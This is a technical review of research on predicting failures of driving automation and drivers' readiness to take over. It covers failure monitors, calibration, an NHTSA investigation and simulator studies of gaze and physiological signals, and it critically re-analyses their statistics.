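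The monitor may not need access to the driving software's internal signals. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared a monitor that used VAD's internal signals with one that used only the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path. The internal monitor had an 87 per cent chance of giving a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, compared with 92 per cent for the simpler monitor and 50 per cent for guessing. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table because a failure meant a planned path that strayed too far from the correct one, not a crash.

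False alarms are hard to avoid because failures are rare. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested RiskMonitor, which predicts whether a planned path will lead to a collision. In simulated emergencies, where about half of the samples led to a collision, 95 per cent of its alarms were correct when it was set to catch half of the collisions. On recordings of real driving, where few plans lead to a collision, only 47 to 63 per cent of its alarms were correct at the same detection rate, depending on the driving model. Results from a test full of emergencies are therefore a poor guide to how often a monitor would raise false alarms on an ordinary commute.

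The warnings also come too late for a handover. In the motorway scene, the car has to start braking 3.6 seconds before it would reach the obstacle, and an average driver with a tablet takes about 3.25 seconds just to start driving. A 1.7-second warning is too short for a gentle stop or a takeover, but it can still trigger hard braking. Xiong and colleagues had the car brake to a standstill whenever RiskMonitor's score was high, and UniAD's collision rate in the simulated emergencies fell from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent.

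### Predicting disengagements on real roads

Drivers' own takeovers provide another source of training data, because drivers often take over when they dislike what the automation is doing. For *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people in cars with level 2 assistance. The recordings contain 1,793 takeovers, over 90 per cent of them started by the driver rather than the system. The researchers trained models to predict a takeover up to three seconds ahead, using radar, video of the road and the driver, and the car's movements and controls.

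With one false alarm allowed per hour, the best model caught 28 per cent of takeovers, but the models were mostly detecting takeovers that had already begun. When the researchers hid the pedals and steering from the models and ended each recording at least a second before the driver began to act, no model caught more than 2 per cent.

Longer recordings and more elaborate models did not help, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the signals contain little advance information. They suggest that measuring gaze or body signals might help. Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to a failure, such as wanting to leave the motorway, and there is no reason to expect a monitor of the automation to predict those takeovers.

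The recordings include forecasts from openpilot, a driver-assistance product that predicts its own disengagements. On a measure that rewards catching takeovers without false alarms, openpilot scored 0.29, compared with 0.77 for the researchers' simple model and 0.12 for guessing. The simple model had the advantage of using the driver's inputs, and the comparison covers only five test routes.

### Calibration

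Forecasts are calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. Suppose a car repeatedly forecasts a 90 per cent chance of driving safely for another ten seconds. If the forecasts are calibrated, the car will manage this about nine times out of ten. If it manages only seven, the forecasts are overconfident.

A monitor can distinguish safe moments from dangerous ones without being well calibrated. If it gave every safe moment a 98 per cent chance of success and every dangerous one 97 per cent, it would separate them perfectly, but those percentages would be a poor basis for deciding whether to send a takeover request. Mediator's fitness score is not a probability, so a score of 4 out of 5 does not mean that the automation has an 80 per cent chance of coping.

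A confidence horizon forecasts a time, and engineers need to calibrate that forecast. If the car predicts with 99 per cent confidence that the automation will last more than eight seconds, engineers can collect many such forecasts and count how often the automation failed sooner than predicted. This takes a lot of driving, because only about one forecast in a hundred should be followed by an early failure.

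Forecasts can be well calibrated on average and still be dangerously wrong in some conditions. Suppose the automation makes 1,000 forecasts that each give a 99 per cent chance of safe driving, and ten of them are followed by failures. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall. But if 980 were made in clear conditions, with two failures, and 20 in glare, with eight, then the failure rate in glare was 40 per cent, not the forecast 1 per cent. Engineers therefore have to check calibration separately in the conditions that make the automation fail.

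The driving software's own uncertainty scores are an unreliable guide to when it will fail. *Centaur* (2025) tested whether a high uncertainty score identified the failures of a driving model called TransFuser. With the highest threshold, the score flagged 7 per cent of failures. Even with the lowest threshold, it flagged only 47 per cent, and it raised so many false alarms that it classified only 35 per cent of all cases correctly.

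### When the car does not notice

If the camera in the motorway scene fails to detect the broken-down vehicle, the next limit the car has detected is the end of the motorway, 55 seconds away. The driver could be ready in six seconds, so the car calculates a safety buffer of 49 seconds when it is eight seconds from a crash. It does not send a request or start a minimum risk manoeuvre. Even excellent driver monitoring would make no difference, because the car has not detected the hazard that makes a handover necessary.

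A separate sensor that fails in different conditions would help more than adding a margin for error, since a disagreement between the two sensors could reveal the problem. A margin of a few seconds around 55 would not reach eight, and the car usually calculates the margin from the same sensor data that caused the error.

The US regulator NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, an assistance system that the driver must supervise, can detect when its cameras cannot see well. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes involving the system, one of them fatal. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021 and added software to detect poor camera visibility. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software missed common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's own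 analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and has not yet established a defect. In July, NHTSA wrote to Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system. It asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage. Anyone calculating a time budget for this kind of failure would need those intervals. In August, NHTSA gave Tesla more time for some of its answers.

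The driver has to notice any failure that the car misses. DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, and Dresden University of Technology tested how well drivers do this (*Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving*, DEKRA, 2024). They had 49 people take a 40-minute drive on a test track in a car that seemed to drive itself. A safety driver in the passenger seat actually controlled it with a joystick hidden behind a low partition. During the drive, the participants read, answered emails or did something else they chose.

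After several uneventful laps, each participant got either a false alarm or a takeover request with a message about a faulty sensor. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning. Nobody took over safely and in time. Six people took over late but kept the car from completely leaving its lane, and 40 took over too late or did not react at all. When the car had made a clear request, participants had their hands on the wheel after an average of 5.1 seconds.

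The earlier request had made the participants more watchful by the time the car drifted, and they were spending about 44 per cent of their time looking at the traffic and the controls, up from 35 per cent. But a slow drift is easy to miss between glances. Their heart rates hardly changed, which DEKRA attributes to most of them not recognising the danger. The test might exaggerate how badly drivers do, because people on a test track with a company employee beside them may feel safer than they would on a public road.

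An earlier test by the same partners, described in TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), included drivers who had no other task. Its 36 participants experienced three failures without a warning: the car drove over the line at a stop sign, drifted into the opposite lane or swerved to avoid an obstacle that did not exist. Drivers with a task on a tablet failed to take over correctly in 58 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the failure, while those who were only watching the automation still failed in 24 to 61 per cent.

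## Can a driver's behaviour before the request predict the takeover?

In the motorway scene, the car also had to predict that its driver would be ready in six seconds. A real car would have to make that prediction before sending the request, while the driver is still looking at the tablet. It can film the driver's eyes and hands, may get a pulse reading from a smartwatch, and can record how long the automation has been on. Several research groups have trained models to forecast the takeover from such data. Their results range from 93 per cent accuracy to hardly better than guessing, and much of the difference comes from what each group trained its model to predict and how it tested the model.

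### How to build a predictor

Researchers first collect data on takeovers, nearly always in a simulator. Participants read, type or play while the car drives itself, and takeover requests interrupt them. Sensors record each participant throughout. For every request, the researchers keep the data from just before it, typically 5 to 15 seconds' worth, and summarise it in a few numbers, such as the share of time spent looking at the road, the average pupil size and the number of peaks in skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress. Most research groups also include information about the task, the car or the driver.

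The window of driver data has to end at the request. Methods that classify the driver's first reaction use later data on purpose, but they give the car no information until it has sent the request. A car that monitored its driver continuously would already have the last ten seconds of data when the obstacle came into view, so the forecast would take almost none of the 4.4 seconds before the car had to brake.

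Each takeover also needs a label, the outcome the model should learn to predict. It could be the takeover time, a class such as "fast" or "slow", or whether the car hit anything. Takeover time depends on which control the driver uses. *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) had 30 drivers end the automation by pressing a pedal, pressing a button or turning the wheel. In an emergency, drivers took longest with the button and came closest to a collision. Only ten drivers used each control in the emergency, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a model trained on button presses learns to predict something different from a model trained on braking, even if both outcomes are called takeover time.

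The model then learns from some of the takeovers, and the researchers test it on the rest. How they divide the takeovers matters because each participant usually contributes several. If a participant has 45 takeovers and a random draw puts 32 in the training data, the model can learn that someone with that pupil size and resting pulse usually takes about two seconds. It will then do well on the other 13 without having learned anything about readiness. To find out whether a model works for new drivers, researchers have to put all of a driver's takeovers in either the training data or the test data.

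Driver-specific data could be useful in a privately owned car, but the car would have few takeovers to learn from because an owner might go months without an urgent request.

### DeepTake

In *DeepTake* (2021), Pakdamanian, Heo and colleagues tried to predict whether a driver would respond to a takeover request, how soon and how well. Earlier models had predicted only the time or the quality of the response, with accuracies of 61 to 79 per cent. Deo and Trivedi had trained their model on observers' ratings of drivers' readiness in videos. Such a model can learn how ready a driver looks to observers, but nobody has checked those ratings against a takeover.

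For DeepTake, 20 people aged 18 to 30 sat at a 30-inch monitor with a gaming steering wheel. They wore eye-tracking glasses and a sensor for pulse and skin conductance, and they answered questionnaires about stress and workload. While the car drove, they talked to the experimenter, used their phones, read articles on a tablet or did arithmetic. Three people's data were unusable, which left 17.

Each participant went through 45 events in about an hour. The car correctly warned of an obstacle in 18 events, failed to warn of an obstacle in 9, and gave a false alarm in 18. A small neural network classified each event using the ten seconds of data before it, the type of task, the questionnaire answers, and the car's speed, lane position and distance to the hazard. The table compares the network's accuracy with that of the best of six other methods, which combines many decision trees.

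| Outcome | Classes | DeepTake | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The driver presses the takeover buttons or does not | 96% | 92% |
| Takeover time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, over 6.1 s | 93% | 73% |
| Quality | The car moves sideways by less than 3.5 m, 3.5 to 7 m, or 7 to 10 m | 83% | 82% |

The classes for takeover time are too wide for the motorway scene. With a time budget of seven seconds, the car has to start braking 3.4 seconds after the request. A driver who takes over after 2.7 seconds is in time, and one who takes over after 6 seconds is much too late. Both fall into the middle class, so even a perfect classifier could not distinguish them. Pakdamanian and colleagues also tried five classes, but the average accuracy fell to 77 per cent, and the new middle class, from 2.6 to 4.7 seconds, still included the 3.4-second deadline.

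The quality classes assume that the driver should change lanes. A sideways movement of 3.5 to 7 metres counted as high quality, a larger one as medium and a smaller one as low. A driver who braked to a safe stop behind the obstacle would therefore have been rated low.

The 96 per cent for intention may partly reflect differences between the events rather than between the drivers. Drivers had nothing to avoid in the 18 false alarms and could reasonably ignore them. If the recorded distance to the hazard differed when there was no hazard, the model could have predicted some of those cases without any data about the driver.

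Pakdamanian and colleagues give two descriptions of how they divided the data. In one passage, they randomly assign 70 per cent to training, 15 per cent to deciding when to stop training and 15 per cent to the final test. In another, about cross-validation, they keep each participant in a single group. If the headline figures come from the random split, the model was trained on other events from the same people it was tested on. If they come from the separated groups, the evidence that DeepTake works for drivers it was not trained on comes from 17 young adults.

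The data set's "about 2 million observations" do not change this, because they come from 765 events with 2,560 readings each, and readings taken a fraction of a second apart from the same person add little information. DeepTake's lead over the other methods is also odd. With the same inputs, it was 20 points ahead on takeover time but only one point ahead on quality. Such an uneven lead needs to be replicated with new drivers before anyone designs a car that relies on it.

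The test conditions were also easier than the motorway scene. There was no surrounding traffic, and the warning came about 13 seconds before the obstacle. The researchers told participants that they had to stay attentive and were responsible for safety at all times, which is closer to level 2 automation than to level 3. Events occurred every minute or so, so participants had little chance to forget about the road.

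### What the body signals mean

*Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023), by a Michigan team for the AAA Foundation, compared different signals and window lengths. In a simulator, 32 people with an average age of 26 played Tetris until the car asked them to take over. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, predicted best. Windows of 9 to 14 seconds worked best, with a peak at 11 seconds, close to the ten seconds that the DeepTake team chose after starting with 2 and 18.

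Skin conductance was the most important signal, followed by heart rate. This ranking shows which signals the model relied on most, but even the top signal may be a weak predictor. Skin conductance is also harder for carmakers to measure than eye movements, which a cabin camera can track. It needs a sensor on the skin, and one in the steering wheel wouldn't work while the driver is holding a tablet. A smartwatch could measure it if the driver wore one. The team also saw great potential in models that adapt to an individual driver.

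It is also unclear what a high reading means. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 drivers who had no task, held a conversation or did an auditory memory task. Mental work normally makes people sweat more, but in one of the two scenes, drivers had about five skin responses with no task, three during the conversation and two during the memory task. They also rated the takeover as less mentally demanding after the memory task than after no task.

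Azimi and colleagues suggest that having nothing to do but watch an automated car drive is tense, because the driver is waiting for something to go wrong. The length of the recordings may also explain the result, since the number of skin responses per minute did not differ reliably. In either case, a model trained only on Tetris players could misjudge a driver who was watching the road with empty hands.

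Eye movements are easier to record in a car. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) combined three measures from the five seconds before a request: pupil area, the duration of fixations (when the eyes rest on one spot) and the duration of saccades (the quick jumps between fixations). They treated the result as a sign of situation awareness, although they did not measure it directly. Pupils also respond to light, so a bright screen could change the score without changing how much the driver knew about the road.

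The best model, which also used the driver's age, gender and experience, the task and the type of takeover, classified 81.8 per cent of reaction times correctly. The eye-movement score contributed more than any other input. But the test set was a fifth of 108 trials, or about 22, so the model classified 18 correctly, only two more than the second-best of the seven methods (72.7 per cent). With so few trials, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 93 per cent. The data were also split randomly by trial, and each driver had four trials, so the same driver could appear in both the training and the test data.

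The model predicted the time until the driver pressed a "takeover" button on a touch screen. In half the trials there was no event ahead, and in the others the driver had to take an exit, so the model was not trained on avoiding a hazard. Wan and colleagues also had to drop 15 of their 42 participants because of incomplete eye recordings, lost signals or abnormal responses. A car would need some other estimate for a driver whose eyes it could not track.

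### Predictions in seconds

A car must predict takeover time in seconds to compare it with a braking deadline. Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) at Delft tried to predict this time in *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, using 479 takeovers by 57 drivers. The data appear to come from the same experiment as the Delft study of takeover speed and quality described earlier.

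The researchers compared 13 driver characteristics, such as age, annual mileage, trust in the automation and attitude to risk, with perceived spare capacity. Perceived spare capacity is how capable drivers felt minus how demanding they found the takeover. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight. The first row is a baseline, calculated from the published results, that predicts the average time for every takeover.

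| Information used | Typical error | Variation in takeover time explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 s | 0% |
| 13 driver characteristics | 1.30 s | 1% |
| Perceived spare capacity | 1.22 s | 13% |
| Both | 1.21 s | 14% |

Knowing a driver's spare capacity improved the prediction by about a tenth of a second. Liang and colleagues nevertheless call it a strong predictor, largely because of a second analysis. They grouped the takeovers by spare capacity and calculated the average takeover time for each group. These averages fell almost in a straight line, by a third of a second for each extra point of spare capacity, with a correlation of −0.98. But averaging removes the differences between individual takeovers, which a car has to predict. Drivers who feel overloaded are slower on average, but any one of them may still take over quickly.

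Even the tenth of a second has not yet been forecast, because drivers rated their spare capacity after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone. One of the statements they rated was "I responded to the takeover request promptly", so the predictor included the driver's own opinion of how quickly they had responded. Liang and colleagues propose finding eye or heart signals to replace the questionnaire. Such signals would have to reflect spare capacity before the request, and would probably do so less well than asking the driver.

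Gonçalves, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *It Matters Who Is Behind the Wheel*, got much smaller errors using data from before the request. The team came from the University of Leeds, an Australian university and Seeing Machines, which makes driver monitoring systems and helped to fund the work. They analysed 105 takeovers by 33 drivers in a level 2 simulator. At different points in the drive, each driver faced a memory task, a grey screen that blocked the view for three seconds at a time to imitate glances at a phone, or both. The model used five seconds of gaze data, along with facts about the driver and the scene, to predict when the driver would first steer or brake.

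The Leeds model's predictions were wrong by 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 0.94 seconds at Delft. But reactions at Leeds were easier to predict, because the events were three or four seconds from a collision and drivers in such urgent situations all react within a narrow range. Predicting the average for every driver would have given a typical error of only 0.43 to 0.46 seconds, and the model reduced this to 0.34. The baseline is a range because Gonçalves and colleagues give two figures for the variation their model explains, 44 and 35 per cent, when the two should be the same.

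In the earlier example of a confidence horizon, the driver forecast had an assumed error of 1.5 seconds, and a forecast safety buffer of two seconds had a 13 per cent chance of being a safety gap. Shrinking the error by the same proportion as the Delft model did would lower that chance to 12 per cent, and the Leeds reduction would lower it to 9 or 10 per cent. Both results somewhat overstate the models' benefit, because the time until a driver first steers or brakes is easier to predict than the time until the driver can drive safely.

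The two groups disagree about whether it helps to know who is driving. At Leeds, advanced driver training was the most influential input, ahead of blinking behaviour, which indicates fatigue. Driving experience and age also ranked high. At Delft, 13 driver characteristics together were almost useless for prediction. The choice of participants may explain some of this difference. The Leeds sample included 12 people with advanced training, such as police and ambulance drivers, but few people who drive ordinary cars have such training. The Leeds model also had data on only about three takeovers per driver, and a combination of age, experience and training can nearly identify one person among 33. Unless the model was tested on different drivers from those it was trained on, its predictions could have relied on identifying some of them. Gonçalves and colleagues present the Leeds work as preliminary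 and say they used the model to analyse the data, not to make predictions for other drivers.

### Drivers who are quick to the controls but slow to decide

An older experiment suggests that takeover time may be the wrong thing to predict. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, tested 89 drivers in a moving simulator at Daimler. The drivers worked on a visual task while the car followed an SUV along a motorway. They got two easy takeover requests, with 12 seconds to respond. After about 26 minutes of automated driving, the SUV suddenly changed lanes and revealed a broken-down vehicle, while passing cars blocked the left lane. The car requested a takeover and began to brake gently, but if the driver did not intervene, it would hit the vehicle 4.9 to 6.6 seconds after the request.

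Zeeb and colleagues divided the drivers into low-, medium- and high-risk groups according to how they had shared their gaze between the task and the road. All three groups got their hands and feet to the controls equally quickly, but the high-risk drivers reacted later and more often inappropriately. The researchers conclude that the length of a takeover depends more on thinking than on moving. In their model, a driver gets physically ready while still working out what is happening. A driver who has glanced at the road regularly has less to work out.

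If attentive and inattentive drivers reach the controls at the same speed, a model whose label is the time of an early movement can learn little from gaze, even when gaze reveals who will decide badly. In DeepTake and in the study by Wan and colleagues, takeover time ends with a button press, which may require less thought than choosing between braking and steering. Gonçalves and colleagues removed mirror glances from their model because the glances did not improve its predictions. However, their label was how quickly the driver first steered or braked, and a driver who checks a mirror may respond no faster yet be much less likely to swerve into another car.

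Zeeb and colleagues compared groups, so their result does not show how often gaze would correctly predict an individual driver's takeover. They also designed the final event so that some drivers would fail, which makes differences easier to see than in a milder takeover. The evidence from gaze habits is still better than most, because these habits relate to the decision itself and the sample was large for this field.

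### The driver's state or the situation

Some researchers doubt that the driver's state matters much compared with what is on the road. Azimi and colleagues compared a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped with a crashed vehicle in the left lane. They timed each takeover from the driver's first input until the car was clear of the hazard. Drivers with no other task took about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crash. Drivers also braked harder for the pedestrian. Conversation and the memory task changed the duration by less than a second in either scene, and neither had a statistically significant effect.

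The result is weaker evidence against monitoring drivers than it seems. Timing started only when the driver acted, so if a distracted driver had sat still for three seconds first, that delay would not have been counted. Both tasks were auditory and left the eyes and hands free, whereas in the wider literature holding a device delays drivers most. A person standing in the road also requires a different manoeuvre from a wreck in the next lane, so the two would take different amounts of time whatever the driver had been doing. Azimi and colleagues themselves want cars to use information about both the hazard and the driver.

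Other evidence that the situation matters is stronger. The model by Gold and colleagues, described earlier, gave more weight to time budget and traffic than to the non-driving task. The Delft data also allow a fairly direct comparison, although for perceived spare capacity rather than performance. Traffic density and task difficulty together explained 18 per cent of the variation in perceived spare capacity, with traffic weighted more than five times as heavily as the task. The 13 driver characteristics explained 20 per cent. A model with both sets of variables explained 39 per cent, almost exactly the sum, so each set explained variation that the other did not.

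These findings conflict less than they appear to, because how much a factor explains depends on how much the experimenter varies it. Azimi and colleagues used two very different hazards and two mild tasks, so the hazard was likely to have the larger effect. Zeeb and colleagues gave every driver nearly the same emergency and let their gaze vary. Wan and colleagues compared only two visual tasks and two undemanding scenes, and neither the task nor the scene significantly affected reaction time.

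A car deciding whether to send a request is closer to the situation in the Zeeb experiment, because the obstacle and the traffic are already fixed and its sensors can measure both. It should use those measurements, which are easier to obtain and probably more reliable than the driver's pulse. But it still has to predict whether this particular driver can cope, and it can't do that from the average driver's response to dense traffic.

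Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested how much drivers differ when they all face the same situation. Each of 113 drivers faced one critical takeover at 110 km/h, with a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead and two faster cars approaching in the left lane. The label was whether the driver hit anything, which is much more relevant to predicting a safe takeover than the time of a button press. Sixty-three drivers avoided a collision and 50 did not. Because each driver contributed only one takeover, no driver could appear in both the training and test data.

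The predictors came from laboratory tests of memory, attention and coordination and from facts such as annual mileage, not from behaviour before the request. The best model was right for 71 per cent of drivers, compared with 56 per cent for always predicting success. Drivers who had better spatial memory or drove more did better. Surprisingly, those who were better at suppressing distractions and impulses did worse. The researchers suggest that these drivers may have concentrated too hard on the reading task to switch away from it easily.

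The researchers chose that model from 32,767 combinations of 15 measures, using the same prediction errors that give its 71 per cent accuracy. With so many candidates, some will fit well by luck. The model that used all 15 measures was right for only 60 per cent of drivers, which is probably nearer to what a new group would show. The groups also differed in situation awareness. When Schnebelen and colleagues asked drivers afterwards to mark the vehicles that had been around them, those who had avoided a collision remembered more of them correctly. A car cannot run that test before a request, but it could record whether the driver had looked at the surrounding traffic.

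The researchers excluded five other participants, either because of technical problems or because the driver swerved into the emergency lane, lost control or did not respond at all. A car would most need to predict takeovers like these, but a model cannot learn to do so from data that leave them out.

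## Can a driver's first reaction to the request reveal a failing takeover?

A takeover request lets the car observe how a driver tries to return to driving, whereas before the request it can only observe how they behave while not driving. A driver who looks from a tablet to the instruments and back to the tablet seems more likely to fail than one who looks from the tablet to the road and then checks a mirror. The car can record either sequence before the driver touches the wheel. Herzberger and colleagues based the diagnostic takeover request on this idea.

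The researchers turned to the driver's first reaction to the request because they knew of no valid criteria for predicting takeover quality from what the driver does beforehand. They also doubted that body signals would soon provide any. Electrodes that measure brain activity are expensive and impractical in a car. Skin conductance changes with temperature, and stress and anger produce similar readings. Cameras that track gaze are cheap, small and need no contact with the driver, but it is not yet known which glances precede a bad takeover.

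Herzberger's German dissertation, *Erfassung der Übernahmefähigkeit von Fahrpersonen* (2023; "assessing drivers' ability to take over"), describes three earlier studies that tried other ways of assessing this ability. The first estimated from drivers' glances how involved they were in the driving. The second tested whether passengers' judgments could serve as a benchmark, and the third combined expert interviews, a simulator study and an online study to assess drivers by observing them. Schwalm and Herzberger outlined the idea of judging drivers by their first reaction to the request at a workshop in 2018. Herzberger, Eckstein and Schwalm then presented it at a conference in Aachen that year, in *Detection of Missing Takeover Capability by the Orientation Reaction*. The group has since patented the method, though it still regards prediction from behaviour before the request as the main goal.

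### How the method works

Researchers do the first three steps in advance, and the car repeats the last two at every handover:

1. Send takeover requests to many drivers and record where each of them looks afterwards, and in what order.
2. Label each takeover as safe or unsafe once it is over.
3. Find the glance sequences that are typical of unsafe takeovers.
4. On the road, send a request, record the driver's first glances and compare them with those sequences.
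5. If they match, start a fallback early, such as a minimum risk manoeuvre or a switch to a higher level of automation. Otherwise, let the driver take over.

How drivers look around after the request could show that they are unready, whether they are tired or absorbed in a game, so the car doesn't need to identify the cause. It also reveals the problem sooner than steering or braking does, because drivers look around first.

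All of this depends on the hypothesis that drivers look around differently before a safe takeover than before an unsafe one. If they don't, tracking their gaze won't help predict whether a takeover will be safe, however accurate the camera is.

### Two simulator studies

Herzberger tested the hypothesis with 50 drivers aged 20 to 69, in a BMW body surrounded by a curved screen. The scene was almost the same as the motorway scene described earlier. After driving itself for 15 minutes, the car came upon the broken-down vehicle, which had its hazard lights on but no warning triangle. Fast traffic had filled the left lane for the previous two minutes.

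Half of the drivers could play Tetris on a tablet in the centre console, while the other half had no task. Herzberger and colleagues describe the game as misuse because the automation was level 2, which requires drivers to watch the road. They chose this set-up because they wanted about half of the takeovers to fail, so that they would have enough successes and failures to compare.

A takeover counted as safe if the driver made an emergency stop in front of the broken-down vehicle or moved into the free right lane. It counted as unsafe if the driver hit the vehicle or the guardrail, or swerved into the lane with faster traffic. (The published definition places this traffic in the right lane, which must be a slip, since that lane was free.) Unlike DeepTake's quality classes, these labels do not penalise drivers for braking, but they count a stop in the middle of a motorway as a success, even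 though the car could have made the same stop by itself.

The second study repeated the scene with 38 other drivers, aged 18 to 65, in a different simulator. The researchers measured the first cockpit and copied the positions of the mirrors and displays. In the first study, drivers had worn a head-mounted eye tracker, which had trouble with sudden head movements. In the second, four cameras in the cockpit tracked drivers' eyes, which is closer to what a production car could do.

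The published percentages correspond to these numbers of unsafe takeovers:

| Group | First study | Second study | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task | 8 of 25 (32%) | 3 of 17 (18%) | 11 of 42 (26%) |
| Tetris | 18 of 25 (72%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 30 of 46 (65%) |
| All drivers | 26 of 50 (52%) | 15 of 38 (39%) | 41 of 88 (47%) |

In the first study, the drivers who failed had rated themselves about as awake as those who succeeded, so differences in tiredness probably don't explain the result.

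### Where the drivers looked

The researchers distinguished six places where a driver might look: the road ahead, the centre display, the instruments behind the steering wheel, the rear-view mirror and the two side mirrors. They left out the side windows because tracking glances at them would have needed extra hardware. They recorded each driver's reaction as a sequence of up to three places. The first seems to be where the driver was already looking when the request came.

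The results table in *Erfassung der Übernahmefähigkeit von Fahrpersonen* lists 24 sequences, twelve of which were each shown by only one driver. The version below combines those twelve and gives the number of unsafe takeovers for each sequence.

| Order of glances | First study | Second study | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre display, road | 4 of 6 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Centre display, road, instruments | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
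| Centre display, road, left mirror | 1 of 2 | – | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Centre display, road, rear-view mirror | – | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Centre display, instruments, road | 8 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Road only | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Road, instruments, road | 5 of 9 | 2 of 5 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Road, left mirror, road | 0 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Road, rear-view mirror, road | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 (0%) |
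| Road, right mirror, road | 0 of 2 | – | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Instruments, road, instruments | – | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Rear-view mirror, road, instruments | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Twelve sequences shown by one driver each | 5 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 8 of 12 (67%) |

Herzberger and colleagues highlight the three sequences that more than one driver showed and that ended in an unsafe takeover more than half of the time. All three start at the centre display. Of the 41 drivers who started there, 29 had an unsafe takeover (71 per cent), compared with 12 of the 47 who started elsewhere (26 per cent). The researchers suggest that drivers who had not looked down at the display could still notice their surroundings out of the corner of their eye, and some may have spotted the obstacle early.

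Only four of the 88 drivers looked in the right mirror during these first glances, even though the free lane was on the right. Thirteen looked in the left mirror. Some drivers may have checked the right lane later or through the side window, so these counts don't show how many changed lanes without looking.

### Sequences that fit by chance

Six places allow 150 different three-step sequences if each glance goes to a different place from the one before. The two studies had 88 drivers in total, so most sequences never occurred, and most of those that did were rare. Some will therefore look dangerous by chance. If only one driver shows a sequence and that driver crashes, the sequence has a failure rate of 100 per cent. About 47 per cent of all takeovers were unsafe, so two drivers who share a sequence would both fail about 22 per cent of the time even if the sequence were unrelated to the outcome.

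After the first study, the researchers reported several glance sequences that had occurred only before unsafe takeovers. Only one was seen in more than one driver. Three drivers looked at the centre display, then the road, then the instruments. The chance that three drivers picked at random from that study would all have taken over unsafely is 13 per cent. In the second study, two of the five drivers who looked in this order took over safely. In the merged data, eight sequences still occur only before unsafe takeovers, each from a single driver.

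Even the best-supported sequence is uncertain. Seventeen drivers looked from the centre display to the instruments and then to the road, and 12 of them failed. The true failure rate could plausibly be from 47 to 87 per cent, and the low end is no worse than the average for all drivers.

### Trying the patterns on new drivers

A fair test would be to choose the dangerous sequences from one group of drivers and then measure how well they predict the takeovers of another. Herzberger and colleagues studied a second group, but they merged the two and looked for dangerous sequences in all 88 drivers instead of testing sequences from the first group on the second.

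Their table contains enough information to do so. The simplest list is every sequence that ended badly more than half the time in the first study. If the car predicts an unsafe takeover whenever a driver shows one of these sequences, it is correct for 42 of the 50 drivers in the first study, or 84 per cent. That figure is inflated because the list came from the same drivers. For the 38 new drivers, the car is correct 24 times, or 63 per cent. Predicting a safe takeover for everyone would have been correct for 61 per cent of them.

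For the new drivers, the list correctly flags 10 of the 15 unsafe takeovers and wrongly flags 9 of the 23 safe ones. If the sequences had no predictive value, a difference at least this large between flagged and unflagged drivers would still occur about 18 per cent of the time. The sequences may have some predictive value, but the second study is too small to confirm it.

Another problem is that 11 of the 38 new drivers showed a sequence that nobody in the first study had shown. The calculation treats all 11 as safe, but four were not. In real cars, drivers would constantly react in ways that match nothing on record, and designers would have to decide whether to trust them.

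The recorded glances also differed between the two studies. Eleven of the 50 drivers in the first study were recorded looking in the left mirror, but only 2 of the 38 in the second were. For the rear-view mirror, the numbers were 1 and 6. The drivers may have behaved differently, or the two eye trackers may have assigned the same glances to different mirrors. If changing the eye tracker alters the glance sequences, researchers would have to collect new data for each camera system.

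### The reaction or the Tetris game

Forty-six drivers had Tetris on a tablet in the centre console, and 41 drivers started at the centre display, so most of those 41 were probably playing. The researchers pooled players and non-players because a real system has to cope with both, but this makes it hard to tell whether the sequences indicate a poor reaction or just which drivers were playing.

The table below compares the list of sequences with two simpler rules. One predicts an unsafe takeover if the driver had the game, and the other predicts one if the driver's glances started at the centre display. The figures are the share of drivers each rule classifies correctly.

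| Rule | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the commoner outcome for everyone | 52% | 61% |
| Unsafe if the driver had the game | 70% | 68% |
| Unsafe if the glances started at the centre display | 74% | 71% |
| Unsafe if the sequence was on the first study's list | 84% | 63% |

On the new drivers, both simple rules did better than the full sequences, although the gap amounts to two or three of the 38 drivers. Neither rule requires a reaction, since a cabin camera can detect before the request that the driver is playing a game or looking at the centre display. Most of the predictive power in these studies therefore comes from information available before the request, not from the driver's response to it.

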